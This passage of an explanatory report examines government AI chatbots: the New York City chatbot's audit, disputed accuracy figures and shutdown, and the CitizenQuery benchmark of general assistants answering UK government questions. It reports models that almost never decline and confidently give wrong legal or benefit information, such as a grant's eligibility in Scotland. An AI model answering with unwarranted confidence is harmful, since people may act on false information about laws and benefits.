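The city expanded the chatbot in March 2025 to cover general city services. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it still gave inconsistent answers. When auditors asked about business waste disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked the same question again and received a detailed answer. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response.

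The city's technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, but the auditors calculated that the office's August 2025 figures would have ranged from 84.8% to 92.7% if it had divided by the number of questions people asked. Neither city figure is comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because the Government Digital Service often marked incomplete answers as inaccurate, whereas New York's rate left out responses that the office had classed as having "Room for Improvement".

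The office and the auditors also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 responses, 50 of them negatively. The office divided the negative ratings by all responses and got about 2%, while the auditors divided them by the 70 ratings and got 71%. Neither figure is an error rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, and someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

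More than two years after the chatbot's launch, officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move it out of beta testing. A "beta" label can prepare people for faults during a short trial, but if it never comes off, it becomes just another general disclaimer. The same could happen with GOV.UK Chat, which the Government Digital Service still called "experimental" three months after its official launch.

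By January 2026, visitors to New York's chatbot had to accept its limitations before using it. That month, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), and a message on its page said the beta test had ended.

### General assistants and the missing "I don't know"

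People can also ask general assistants about government services, though these assistants don't speak for the government. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 models answer such questions about the UK. Working with the Open Data Institute in London, they used a model to generate 22,066 questions and expected answers from GOV.UK pages. They asked seven models 7,355 of these questions and four OpenAI models a sample of 500. None of the models could search the web.

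The researchers used software to split each answer into separate claims and compare them with the facts in the expected answer. The score runs from 0 to 1:

- Precision (P) = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- Recall (R) = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1
- Score = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

| Model | Average score | Median score | Questions it declined |
|---|---|---|---|
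| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% |

The averages are lower than the medians because a minority of very poor answers pulled them down. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored about 0.96 or more, so a user could get several good answers in a row and then a bad one without warning.

The scores may be too high. Claude's answers contained nearly 17 more claims on average than the expected answers, so Claude could score 0.87 only if the marking software found support for many of them in a short reference text. However, the researchers found that the software's marks agreed well with human judgements on a sample.

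Some of the mistakes could have cost people money. The Open Data Institute reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly told a parent that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order, and that Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. Full Fact found similar mix-ups between the UK's nations. Stronger models have since appeared, and an assistant that searches GOV.UK may avoid some of these errors.

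The models almost never declined to answer. Majithia and colleagues suggest that companies may avoid admitting ignorance because it could put them at a competitive disadvantage. They argue that assistants need to tell users that their answers can be wrong, since users may otherwise act on outdated or false information about laws and benefits.

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. This figure can't be compared directly with the benchmark, because the system failed to understand some of the questions it didn't answer. But the developers also withhold some answers deliberately. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that when guidance is limited, a partial answer that acknowledges the gap, or no answer, is better than a misleading one. GOV.UK's users tend to believe whatever it publishes, so this approach has an advantage over a general disclaimer.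 It warns users about the particular question they asked and gives them no wrong answer to believe.
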